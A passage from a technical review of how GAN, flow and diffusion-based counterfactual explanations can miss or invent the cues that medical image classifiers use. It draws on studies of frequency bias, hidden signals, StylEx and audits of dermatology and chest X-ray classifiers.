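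Another study, *Biased data, biased AI*, used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. Features from a network trained only on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers identified it with more than 86% accuracy.

Howard and colleagues also estimated how much the signatures inflate results. They trained networks to predict 58 properties, such as mutations and tumour stage, both with slides from the same hospital allowed in the training and test data and with each hospital's slides confined to one or the other. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Of 56 properties that the networks could predict without this separation, 20 were no longer detectable with it. Some of the decline may come from the ordinary difficulty of working with an unfamiliar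 hospital, but a loss this widespread strongly suggests that many networks had been using the signatures.

GAN counterfactuals for one of these classifiers might turn pinker or more purple, and a pathologist would suspect that the classifier relies on stain colour. That finding would be correct but incomplete, because standardising the colours would leave the texture signature in place. Whether the counterfactuals could also show the texture depends on how generators reproduce fine detail.

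### Why fine detail is hard to generate

A typical generator starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages into a full-sized image. After each enlargement, it passes small filters over the grid, which compute a new value for each position from the values around it. The early stages can produce only coarse patterns, so the finest ones have to come from the last stages, where the grid is large and each filter covers only a small part of it at a time.

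Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved a theorem about what this does to a filter. If a filter is k pixels wide, the grid is d pixels wide and the filter's initial weights are random and independent, then the correlation between the filter's effects on two diagonally neighbouring frequencies is

$$|\mathrm{corr}(U,V)| = \frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

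A filter 5 pixels wide gives a correlation of 0.23 on an 8 by 8 grid and 0.995 on a 128 by 128 grid. On the larger grid, the filter can hardly strengthen one frequency without also strengthening its neighbours, because it has only 25 weights to control more than 16,000 frequencies. This limits low frequencies less, since every stage of the generator can help shape them.

The theorem describes single filters, and a generator has many, so it establishes a handicap but not its size. To measure the effect, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal swapped the high and low frequencies of the CelebA faces by reversing the sign of every second pixel in a chessboard pattern. Reversing the same pixels again restores the original, so no information is lost. A generator with no preference for low frequencies should learn the swapped faces just as well as the originals. They restored the generated images before scoring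 them, so the FIDs below (lower is better) are comparable.

| Generator | Ordinary faces | Swapped faces | Swapped faces, modified generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 21.0 | 328.7 | 20.7 |
| Progressive GAN | 8.7 | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.1 | 343.6 | 7.2 |

Two of the three generators failed completely. The modified generator in the last column first draws coarse patterns and then shifts them to high frequencies by a fixed calculation. For two of the designs, it did nearly as well as on ordinary faces. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal concluded that the failure comes mainly from the generator, because the discriminator had successfully guided the modified one.

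The swap also counters the objection that generators might neglect fine detail simply because photographs contain so little of it, since the high frequencies were the strong ones in the swapped images. But the test is extreme because it turns the whole face into fine detail, and it doesn't show how well StyleGAN2 would reproduce faint grain on an ordinary photograph.

Raising the resolution can help a GAN reproduce fine textures, but not pixel-level noise. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal give the example of a bird whose feathers alternate between black and white 64 times across the picture. This is the highest frequency possible in an image 128 pixels wide. At 1024 pixels, each repeat takes up 16 pixels and is no longer fine detail for the generator. Noise that differs from one pixel to the next remains at the highest frequencies whatever the resolution, but shrinking an image averages much of it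 away. A classifier that reads X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels may never receive the sensor noise of the original, so sensor noise is a more serious concern for classifiers that work at full resolution.

### Too much fine detail, of the wrong kind

Measurements often show more high-frequency content in GAN images than in real ones, although the points above might suggest that GAN images are too smooth. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) note in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* that many studies found this excess, and they tested the generator and the discriminator separately to learn why.

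To test the generator, Schwarz and colleagues removed the discriminator and trained the network to reproduce ten given images pixel by pixel. In one set of images, a low and a high frequency were equally strong, and how well the generator learned each depended on how it enlarged its grid. With bilinear enlargement, which fills in new pixels by blending their neighbours, it learned the low frequency early but reproduced the high one poorly throughout. When it copied the nearest pixel instead, it also learned the high frequency more slowly, but eventually succeeded. When it inserted zeros between pixels, it learned both at about the same speed but tended to leave a checkerboard pattern at the very highest frequencies. It learned to remove the checkerboard when the researchers added a penalty for errors in the spectrum. They concluded that enlargement alone can't explain why GAN spectra are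 wrong.

To test the discriminator, they removed the generator and adjusted the pixels of the fake images directly. The discriminator guided the pixels equally well at high and low frequencies when both were strong, but it had trouble with weak frequencies, whether high or low. High frequencies are weak in natural photographs, which makes it look as though the discriminator can't detect fine detail.

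A GAN therefore has trouble reproducing a scanner's grain, because the generator's last layers have little freedom to shape it and the discriminator gives poor guidance about such a faint signal. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal attribute the problem to the generator and Schwarz and colleagues stress the discriminator, but their experiments are compatible. The swapped faces had a strong high-frequency signal, and Schwarz and colleagues also found that the discriminator worked well when that signal was strong.

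Schwarz and colleagues then fitted a simple curve to the top quarter of each image's frequency range and trained a classifier to tell real images from those of a finished generator using only that curve. For StyleGAN2, the classifier was right 92% of the time for cats and dogs and 99% for faces, compared with 50% for guessing. The generated faces were this easy to detect despite an excellent FID of 2.8. Adding a second discriminator that looked only at the spectrum lowered the classifier's accuracy to 80% for cats, 66% for dogs and 94% for faces, but the FID got worse in all three cases, most for dogs (from 7.4 to 12.1).

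Even a perfect spectrum would not guarantee the right detail. The compared spectrum records how strong each frequency is but not where its peaks and troughs fall, so two images with the same spectrum can look very different. Two photographs from the same camera, for example, will have equally strong grain but a different grain pattern. A generator can therefore reproduce the general look of grain without reproducing the grain of a particular photograph. A loss based on squared pixel error penalizes the wrong grain more than no grain. If the grain is unpredictable and has variance σ², leaving it out adds σ² per pixel to the expected loss, while adding different grain of the same strength adds 2σ².

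A generator therefore replaces fine detail rather than removing it, so a classifier sensitive to grain might score the reconstruction higher or lower than the photograph. The replacement grain may also change as the search moves the latent code, which could affect the score without anyone noticing.

Some improvements to GANs may make them less suitable for explanations. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, found that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies, where generated images are easy to detect, and that this interferes with the generator's learning of the content. One of their remedies filters the high frequencies out of both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. It improved the FID by 42.5% for one face generator. The images look better, and Li and colleagues report no harm to the fine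 detail. But a discriminator that never receives high frequencies can't train a generator to reproduce a scanner's grain, so generators trained this way are probably a poor choice for finding such a cue.

### What projection onto the range removes

The evidence so far concerns images and generators separately, but *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) shows how passing an image through a generator affects a classifier's output. The method protects classifiers from adversarial examples, which carry a pattern absent from the generator's training data. It inverts each image, as a GAN explanation of a photograph does, and gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

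In a test on handwritten digits, one classifier was right on 99.7% of ordinary images. Shifting each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range in the most damaging direction cut its accuracy to 21.7%. Reconstructing the altered images with the generator raised accuracy to 98.8%, removing almost all of the effect of the pixel changes.

Removing the attacker's pattern makes the defence work, but the inversion would also remove a faint cue that the classifier learned from real images if the generator can't draw it. An explanation that relies on the inversion could therefore miss that cue. The experiment is only an analogy for scanner noise, because the attack was strong enough to see and digits are much simpler than X-rays.

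Later work showed the defence was weaker than it first appeared. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found adversarial examples within the generator's range, which even a perfect projection would leave unchanged. Their attack on the full method succeeded 45% of the time. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later reduced the defence's accuracy to 3%.

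These attacks work because someone designed the patterns to get through the generator. Scanner noise isn't designed that way, so the original result is still the better guide to what happens to it. But the attacks do show that a generator can produce pairs of images that look alike and get different decisions. Zaher and colleagues similarly found that a plain latent search often flips a decision with hardly any meaningful change. A generator can thus erase one faint pattern that affects the classifier and introduce another.

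### A signal hidden in the noise

Some generators use faint patterns. CycleGAN is a widely used method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs. It trains two generators, one for each direction, and requires an image translated to the other kind and back to match the original.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, but the second generator restored details that were not visible in the map, including small dark spots on a roof that the map showed as plain. The first generator had encoded the photograph in the map as a nearly invisible high-frequency signal, and the second had learned to decode it. Chu and colleagues could also alter a map imperceptibly so that the second generator turned it into an aerial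 photograph of their choice.

The network learned to hide the signal without being programmed to, because the training objective rewarded both accurate recovery and realistic maps, and a hidden signal satisfied both. The result also shows that generators can produce faint patterns that another network decodes reliably, even though they are bad at copying the fine detail of a particular photograph.

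The same could happen in a counterfactual explanation. If the training objective rewards the generator for changing a classifier's decision, the generator can add a faint pattern that changes the decision, while also changing the visible part of the image in some plausible way to pass the discriminator. A viewer sees clearer lungs and concludes that the classifier relied on the lungs. The visible change would then be a false positive, and the faint pattern, if it counts as a cue, would be a false negative.

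This is an inference from the CycleGAN result, and how often it happens is unclear. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, GANterfactual's images changed a device classifier's output without properly removing the devices. A hidden signal could explain this, but so could partial fading of the devices, and they did not test which it was.

A hidden signal could also help an explanation. With the loss used by Singla and colleagues, for example, the generator could remove a pacemaker from the counterfactual and use the signal to redraw it when reconstructing the original image. The counterfactual would then show the removal correctly, though the hidden signal might affect the classifier.

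### Which scanner effects can appear

None of these experiments varied a scanner setting and then checked whether a GAN reproduced the difference. The discussion below combines measurements of generators in general with inferences about scanners.

| Effect | In a GAN counterfactual | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Likely to appear | Measured: generators match low frequencies best. Inferred: this extends to scanner settings |
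| Colour balance | Can appear | Measured: audits of dermatology classifiers found it |
| Grain and sensor noise | Probably replaced by the generator's own | Measured: high-frequency spectra are wrong. Inferred: the photograph's own grain is lost |
| Compression blocks | Uncertain | Inferred only |

The dermatology audits also found skin texture as a cue, so GAN counterfactuals can show some textures. Skin texture can be several pixels across and clearly visible, which puts its frequencies well below the highest ones in an image.

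It is uncertain whether GAN counterfactuals can show compression blocks. The common JPEG format divides an image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and the faint edges between them fall in the same places in every image of the same size. A generator might learn this fixed grid more easily than random grain. But if all the training images have the grid, the generator may draw it every time, and the cue will never vary. If only some hospitals compress their images heavily, the grid is both faint and uncommon, so the generator is less likely to learn it. Resizing the images before training would blur or shift the grid for both the generator and the classifier.

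Viewers may still miss effects that a generator can draw. The counts of light and dark pixels that identify race in X-rays depend on brightness and contrast, which a GAN should handle well. But a radiologist who sees a counterfactual slightly greyer than the original may take the difference for a flaw in the generator, since reconstructions often differ a little in tone. Comparing the pixel counts of the reconstruction and the counterfactual would reveal a consistent shift that a viewer could miss.

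## Training the generator together with the classifier

A generator trained on images alone tends to lose small markers and faint textures because its training hardly penalises leaving them out. The main remedy within GANs is to add a penalty for omitting details when their absence changes the classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* introduced StylEx, the best-known example, and also measured how much an ordinary generator misses.

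### How StylEx works

StylEx trains a generator based on StyleGAN2 together with an encoder and a discriminator, while the classifier f stays fixed.

1. The encoder turns x into a latent code, E(x).
2. StylEx appends the classifier's output f(x) to this code.
3. A simple linear layer converts the result into a few thousand numbers, the style coordinates, which control the layers that draw the image.
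4. The generator draws the reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), f(x)).

The training objective is the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(f(x') \,\|\, f(x)\big)$$

The first loss is the usual adversarial loss, and the second is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the latent space smooth. The third penalises differences between x′ and x in their pixels, in another network's responses to them, and in their encoder codes. The fourth, the classifier loss, penalises the classifier gap during training. It is zero when the classifier gives both images the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge.

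In the marker example, erasing the 20 by 20 pixel marker lowers the disease probability from 0.92 to 0.18, which adds 1.65 to the classifier loss but only 0.006 to the pixel loss. StylEx gives the two losses equal weight, so omitting the marker raises the total loss more than 200 times as much as it would with the pixel loss alone. If the classifier ignored the marker, erasing it would add nothing to the classifier loss.

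After training, AttFind searches for style coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To find those that raise the score for a class such as "sick", it starts with images that the classifier does not put in that class.

1. Raise and lower each coordinate in each image, and record how the score changes.
2. Average the changes over all the images, and discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
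3. Select the coordinate with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the images in which this coordinate changed the score by more than a threshold, and repeat with the rest.

The search ends when no images are left or it has found a chosen number of coordinates. People then look at images in which one coordinate changes at a time and describe what they see. For a classifier that judges age from faces, every participant in a user study described the top coordinate with the word "glasses".

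The fourth step can hide a cue even when the generator draws it well. Suppose heart size and a marker both affect the classifier's output, mostly in the same X-rays. If AttFind selects heart size first, it sets those X-rays aside and measures the marker's effect only on the others, where that effect may be small.

### What an ordinary generator missed

The developers also trained a generator without the classifier loss or the classifier's output as an input, to find out what the classifier contributes. They ran AttFind on both generators and counted how many of 1,000 random images changed class when they altered up to ten style coordinates. Every classifier was at least 95% accurate.

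| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Retina: diabetic macular edema | 0% | 100% |
| Wild cats: species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Plants: healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Faces: perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Faces: perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The retina result is the clearest measurement of a false negative in this literature. An accurate classifier must use something in the photographs, yet the search found nothing in the ordinary generator that would change even one decision. When the developers checked the generated retinas, all of them had collapsed into the "healthy" class, because the generator had erased the signs of disease.

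*Explaining in Style* attributes the large differences for retinas and leaves to subtle signs of disease confined to small areas. Faces differ in larger ways, such as glasses, which an ordinary face generator already draws.

A user who sees a result of 0% at least knows that something is wrong. The plant result is more worrying because the ordinary generator changed the decision for 58.2% of the leaves. Each of those images would count as a successful explanation, even if the classifier also used a spot or discoloration that the generator couldn't draw. The face results have the same weakness, since the two generators could change the same number of decisions while showing different cues.

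A decision can fail to flip even when no cue is missing. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely flipped the decision, even when the generator was trained with the classifier, but changing 40 flipped 94% of decisions. The comparison removes the classifier's output and the classifier loss together, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

### Generators trained to change the decision

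StylEx applies its classifier loss only to reconstructions, whereas Singla and colleagues apply theirs to the counterfactual itself. Their training penalises any difference between the probability requested from the generator and the classifier's output for the new image. They compared their method with xGEM, an earlier counterfactual method, and with a CycleGAN trained without the classifier to turn normal X-rays into abnormal ones and back.

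| Diagnosis | Singla and colleagues | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 91% | 91% | 43% |
| Pleural effusion | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 98% | 66% | 57% |

The percentages are the share of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision. A change counted only if the predicted probability moved by more than 0.8, so some of the CycleGAN's failures may still have crossed the usual threshold of 0.5. The methods also differ in more than their use of the classifier, so this comparison isolates the classifier's effect less well than the one for StylEx. Still, the CycleGAN made the most realistic images of the three and often failed to change the decision, so realism alone does not ensure that a counterfactual changes the decision.

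A high flip rate isn't enough either. xGEM matched the new method's flip rate for cardiomegaly and effusion, although its FIDs were two to three times as high. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) points out that when a method inserts unnatural artifacts, it is hard to tell whether the inserted object changed the decision or the classifier was reacting to an unfamiliar kind of image.

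Singla and colleagues also showed six X-rays, with explanations for cardiomegaly, to 12 radiology residents, which gave 72 responses for each type of explanation. The residents rated their understanding of the decision at 3.72 out of 5 with the new counterfactuals and 3.14 with no explanation. In 17 responses, they noticed changes in density, contrast or other attributes unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned shortcuts, but the residents made such comments equally often about images from the CycleGAN, which was trained without the classifier. The changes may therefore come from differences between the two groups of X-rays, or from changes the generators tend to make regardless of the classifier.

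When the residents received no explanation, in 23 responses they either treated a correct decision as understandable or assumed that the classifier reasoned as a radiologist would, for example by measuring the heart's width. An explanation that shows a growing heart would confirm this assumption even if the classifier also used other cues.

### The right score from the wrong cue

A generator that preserves the classifier's output can still lose a cue, because a different cue can produce the same output. This undermines the argument for training the two together, which is that losing a cue would change the output.

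Suppose an image in the marker example shows an average heart, average lungs and a marker, so its values are (0, 0, 1). It scores 1, and the classifier reports disease only because of the marker. If the generator can't draw markers, it can still satisfy the classifier loss with the reconstruction (2, 2, 0), which has an enlarged heart, cloudy lungs and the same score of 1. A search towards "healthy" then lowers the heart and haze values by 0.5 each. The explanation therefore shows a shrinking heart and clearing lungs, although both were average in the original image.

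Even if the encoder in StylEx discards the marker, the generator still receives f(x), the score that the marker helped to produce. It can then draw a substitute cue, which is whatever usually accompanies such a score. The reconstruction losses would penalize a large change to the heart and lungs, so the result would probably be a compromise. None of the experiments on StylEx directly tests for substitute cues.

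If a substitute cue appears, the classifier gap no longer reveals the problem. Erasing the marker used to leave a gap of 4, but training has pushed the gap towards zero. A small gap is therefore much weaker evidence when the generator was trained to reduce it.

The classifier loss also does not correct frozen or entangled cues, because they leave no gap to penalise. Singla and colleagues' loss requires the counterfactual to reach a new score, but the generator can reach it by changing the heart and lungs but not the marker.

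A faint pattern like CycleGAN's hidden signals can also produce the required score. Changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255 adds 0.004 to the pixel loss, which is less than erasing the marker adds. Patterns not much stronger than this can cause ordinary classifiers to mislabel images.

*Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) considers this danger for a generator trained with a similar loss and reports that it did not occur, probably because the generator has to produce natural images and the discriminator makes it difficult to fool the classifier. Neither reason is a strong guarantee, since Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples within a GAN's range, and Schwarz and colleagues found that discriminators give poor guidance about weak signals. A classifier that resists adversarial examples would help, but as *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut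 Removal and Generation* notes, an explanation method should work for any classifier, robust or not.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a later version of StylEx that encourages the reconstruction to produce similar responses inside the classifier as well as a similar output. This should make it harder to substitute one cue for another, because a cloudy lung and a metal marker probably cause different internal responses even when the final scores agree. It would not necessarily prevent substitution by a faint pattern, which could produce similar internal responses too.

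*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still describes it as difficult to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier, the generator's assumptions about images, or artifacts of the search.

### What a flip rate measures

*Explaining in Style* rightly presents its flip rates under the heading "Sufficiency". The black-dot experiment by Fathi and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can flip the classifier's decision every time without changing the main cue.

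A study of chest X-rays shows that the flip rate depends little on which changes the search makes. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022), in *CheXplaining in Style*, trained a version of StylEx for each of three conditions in the CheXpert collection. AttFind had to try 3,040 style coordinates, which took 12 hours. The team's own search, EigenFind, combines the coordinates into directions that capture the generator's main variations and tries only the top eight, which takes five minutes.

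| Diagnosis | AttFind | EigenFind |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 94% | 94% |
| Cardiomegaly | 96% | 95% |
| Pleural effusion | 94% | 91% |

AttFind changes one coordinate at a time and EigenFind changes a blend of many, but the two searches flip almost the same share of decisions. EigenFind is far more convenient, but it probably entangles cues more, since each direction can alter several features at once.

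Singla and colleagues measured the width of the heart relative to the chest, as well as flip rates. The ratio rose when the counterfactual moved towards cardiomegaly and fell when it moved away, and they concluded that the classifier uses clinically relevant information. The measurements show that the counterfactuals changed the heart in the expected direction, but the generator could have changed another cue at the same time, and the classifier could have used one that never changed.

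### Five skin cancer classifiers

The most careful audit with such a generator is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). It examines five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two from smartphone apps. The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections, and each took between a week and a month to train.

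They started from progressive exaggeration and changed it in three ways. First, they replaced the generator's architecture, because the original lost hairs and added lines that were not in the photograph. The new one reproduced the hair, which turned out to be a cue for some of the classifiers. With the original generator, they could easily have missed this cue.

Second, DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator. The original compares a generated image with real images that have a similar classifier score, which rewards the generator for reproducing any feature typical of that group. To show the problem, they trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training set. With the original discriminator, the counterfactuals altered the dot, although the classifier had no reason to use it. With a discriminator that compares generated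 images with all real ones, the counterfactuals left the dot unchanged.

This is good evidence that the new design prevents one kind of false positive. Testing for false negatives would require a classifier that does rely on the dot, to see whether the counterfactuals change it. The new discriminator might make false negatives more likely, since it puts little pressure on the generator to change a second cue once changing the first has produced the desired score.

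Third, they reduced the weight on reconstructing the original image from 100 to 3, stopping when the differences between the "benign" and "malignant" images became apparent. If the earlier images had changed the classifier's output without looking different, a faint pattern would be a likely cause. Lowering the weight allows visible changes, but it doesn't remove any faint ones.

Two dermatologists then compared the benign and malignant versions of each lesion without knowing which was which. They first described the differences in their own words, so they could find cues that nobody had listed in advance. For every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Other differences were less desirable as cues, including the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image.

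DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of tint on real photographs by shifting the colours of 20,260 images and rerunning the classifiers. The results matched the counterfactuals and confirmed that colour is a cue. One classifier, DeepDerm, rated pinker images as more benign, while another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant. However, the frequency of a change in the counterfactuals was a poor guide to its effect on a classifier's output. Pinkness differed most often for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17. No reliable method existed for making similar changes to most of the other attributes, so the findings about them rest on the generated images.

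### What the screening removed

DeGrave and colleagues screened the counterfactuals before the dermatologists described any differences. The two versions of an image had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and both dermatologists had to find them free of serious artifacts. To allow a fair comparison, a lesion stayed in the study only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 images from a collection of 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The researchers used 100 images from the larger collection, taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying device for examining skin).

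Screening makes sense if the aim is to learn from good counterfactuals, but it can also discard evidence of a missing cue. If a classifier relies on something the generator can't change, the counterfactual may fail to cross the threshold, as happened with every retina when the StylEx experiment used the ordinary generator. If the generator can change the cue only clumsily, the result may contain artifacts. Screening removes both kinds of image before anyone describes them. Reporting how often each classifier's counterfactuals failed, and which photographs they came from, would preserve some of this evidence.

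Skin images often contain non-medical marks. DeGrave and colleagues mention rulers and dark corners in dermatoscope images, and pen markings and clothing in clinical photographs. None of these is among the ten most frequent attributes for any of the five classifiers. The classifiers may ignore these marks, but the marks may also have been too rare among the fewer than 200 images examined, or too difficult for the generators to add and remove. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis says little about features that rarely appear in the images they examined, such as patches, and that it does not fully explain how the classifiers decide.

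Entanglement is another limitation. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings. The generators may have learned these as a single change, so the counterfactuals can't show which one the classifier uses.

### A pacemaker that may not be a cue

Atad and colleagues show a counterfactual in which a healthy patient gains a pacemaker as the classifier's prediction changes to cardiomegaly. They take this as a sign that the classifier has learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. A generator trained with a classifier can therefore draw a type of device that ordinary generators often leave out.

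The red-dot experiment suggests another explanation. In this version of StylEx, the discriminator also receives the class that the classifier predicted. If patients with enlarged hearts have pacemakers more often, the discriminator will score images labelled "cardiomegaly" as more realistic when they show pacemakers, whether or not the classifier uses them. Singla and colleagues painted over pacemakers in real X-rays and found little average effect on a cardiomegaly classifier, but that classifier was a different one, trained on a different collection. Repeating their test on the CheXpert classifier would show whether it uses pacemakers.

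Radiologists also assessed these counterfactuals. They listed the signs of each disease, then checked whether those signs appeared when the researchers changed ten healthy X-rays in each of the three most influential directions. Most of the main signs did. But the radiologists checked only for the signs on their list, so they would not have recorded a change to a hospital marker. The dermatologists' free descriptions were a better way to look for shortcuts.

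### Eyes, X-rays and an expert panel

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies StylEx to eight classifiers for outer-eye photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists interpreted the results. Some of the attributes StylEx found were familiar medical signs, such as cataract spokes and an enlarged heart, which suggests that it can recover known signs.

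Training the generator with the classifier also revealed shortcuts. One classifier predicted low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, from photographs of the outer eye, and thicker, denser eyeliner raised its prediction. Anemia is common among women of reproductive age, and the same change raised the prediction that the patient was female. Eyeliner is thin, sharp-edged and medically irrelevant, so this is probably the best evidence that this kind of training can expose a small cue nobody was looking for. It was also a relatively easy case, because eyeliner always sits along the eyelid and the photographs followed a standard protocol, whereas a watermark or chest tube can appear in many places.

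For chest X-rays, darker images raised the prediction of "abnormal". The panel suggested that portable machines were responsible, because hospitals use them at the bedside for sicker patients and their exposure varies more.

The panel discussed only some of what the generators could change. StylEx has 5,952 style coordinates at the image size used, and the researchers narrowed them down in several steps.

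1. They discarded the first 2,048 coordinates, about a third of the total, because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes.
2. They raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15.
3. They kept a coordinate if this happened in roughly 10% of the images of both classes or 20% of one class, adjusting the cut-off so that about ten remained for each classifier. They also required the two directions to have opposite effects.
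4. From the 42 attributes that passed for the eight classifiers, an expert in each field chose 15 for the panel to discuss in detail.

Each step can remove a real cue. The third excludes anything that strongly affects only a small share of patients, as a rare device might. In the last step, the experts favoured changes that were easy to see, did not duplicate others and seemed physiologically plausible. A shortcut such as a scanner artifact is hard to see and has no physiological explanation, so this selection makes one harder to find. Time was short, but the researchers published the complete list of attributes, so readers can examine the other 27.

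The researchers also say that StyleGAN works well for standardised images but can struggle with varied backgrounds, poses and distances, as in clinical photographs of skin. Training one generator took eight days on four specialised chips. The experts saw some changes in the animations that they could not describe or explain, and a cue based on texture or image processing might well be similarly hard to describe or explain.

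## Other generators, and explanations without one

A GAN counterfactual can fail to show a cue because the generator cannot produce it or because people cannot see it. The first problem depends on the generator. Some other methods reproduce a marker or a watermark exactly, and a few use no generator at all. The second affects nearly every method, because researchers design the search for counterfactuals to avoid invisible changes.

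### Networks that run backwards

An invertible network converts an image into a code with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Each operation can be undone, so running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. Every possible image has a code, so the residual and the classifier gap are both zero. The Jacobian J also covers every direction in pixel space, so no part of the pixel gradient disappears.

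Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, use an invertible network h that is also the classifier. It predicts the class whose centre lies closest to the code h(x). To change the prediction from class p to class q, they add a multiple of the difference between the two classes' average codes and run the network backwards:

$$\hat{x} = h^{-1}\big(h(x) + \alpha(\bar{\mu}_q - \bar{\mu}_p)\big)$$

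One value of α puts the image exactly on the decision boundary and another gives a confident prediction, and neither value requires a search. In a test where the only cue was a white dot in one of ten corner pixels, the counterfactuals moved the dot to its new position and left the rest of the image unchanged.

ECINN can explain only invertible classifiers. On four face attributes, these were nearly as accurate as a standard network, with error rates within two percentage points. The edited faces were less convincing, because the method had trouble opening and closing mouths and sometimes left small artifacts.

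Average codes can also hide rare cues. If 4% of the images in one class carry a watermark and none in the other class do, the difference between the average codes contains only about 4% of the change that a watermark makes, so the counterfactual would show at most a faint trace of it.

To explain an ordinary classifier, researchers can use an invertible network as the generator instead of a GAN. One type, the normalizing flow, is trained so that the codes of real images follow a bell curve. Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, a 2023 method by Dombrowski and colleagues, searches among such codes.

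A flow can draw any image, but the search doesn't change every feature equally easily. Consider an idealised flow that only shifts, stretches and rotates the data. For such a flow, JJᵀ equals Σ, the covariance of the training images, so a latent step changes the image by

$$\delta x \propto JJ^{\top} g = \Sigma g$$

Each independent feature therefore moves in proportion to its gradient multiplied by its variance in the training images. Suppose 5% of the training X-rays in the running example have a marker, and heart and haze each have a variance of 1. The marker's variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the gradient (1, 1, 4) becomes an image step in the proportions (1, 1, 0.19). When the score reaches 0, heart and haze have each fallen by 0.91 and the marker by only 0.17. The marker accounts for 28% of the fall in the score, compared with 89% in the smallest sufficient change.

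With a flow, the search changes faint detail much less than strong detail. If grain varies by 2 grey levels and a broad shadow by 40, the search moves the grain 400 times less for the same gradient. These figures are only a guide, because a real flow also transforms the data nonlinearly. A flow reconstructs images exactly and so never erases a cue, but the search may still leave a rare or faint one almost unchanged. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) also notes that invertible models restrict what these methods can express and scale poorly to high-resolution images.

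### Diffusion in pixels and in codes

Diffusion methods usually begin by mixing the photograph with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

A diffusion model removes noise step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. A pixel-space model does this on the image itself, so no short latent code limits what it can generate.

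The noise still destroys information. With α at 0.9 and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, its standard deviation is about 40 grey levels. A white marker on a black background remains easy to detect because hundreds of neighbouring pixels are bright. Grain of 2 grey levels is about 21 times weaker than the noise, so the model has to generate new grain. Pixel-space diffusion should therefore preserve small marks much better than faint textures. The search by Fathi and colleagues exposed black dots and medical devices, which agrees with the prediction for small marks.

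Latent diffusion saves computation by working on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder's encoder compresses the image, the diffusion model edits the compressed version, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels. The explanation can therefore show only what the decoder can produce, just as a GAN's images are limited to what its later layers can produce. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, present the compression as an advantage, because the search can be focused on content while the decoder fills in "unimportant, high-frequency image details". A classifier of tissue slides might depend on such details, even though they may be unimportant to a person.

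The decoder can also produce patterns that people can't see. When Farid and colleagues searched the autoencoder's codes directly, they got only imperceptible changes, and they got visible ones once they added the diffusion model.

They then added a filter to remove more of the invisible changes. A diffusion model that takes a class name as input predicts slightly different noise with and without that name, and the difference indicates what the diffusion model associates with the class. At each position in the compressed image, the filter sets the classifier's gradient to zero if the angle between the gradient and this difference exceeds a threshold.

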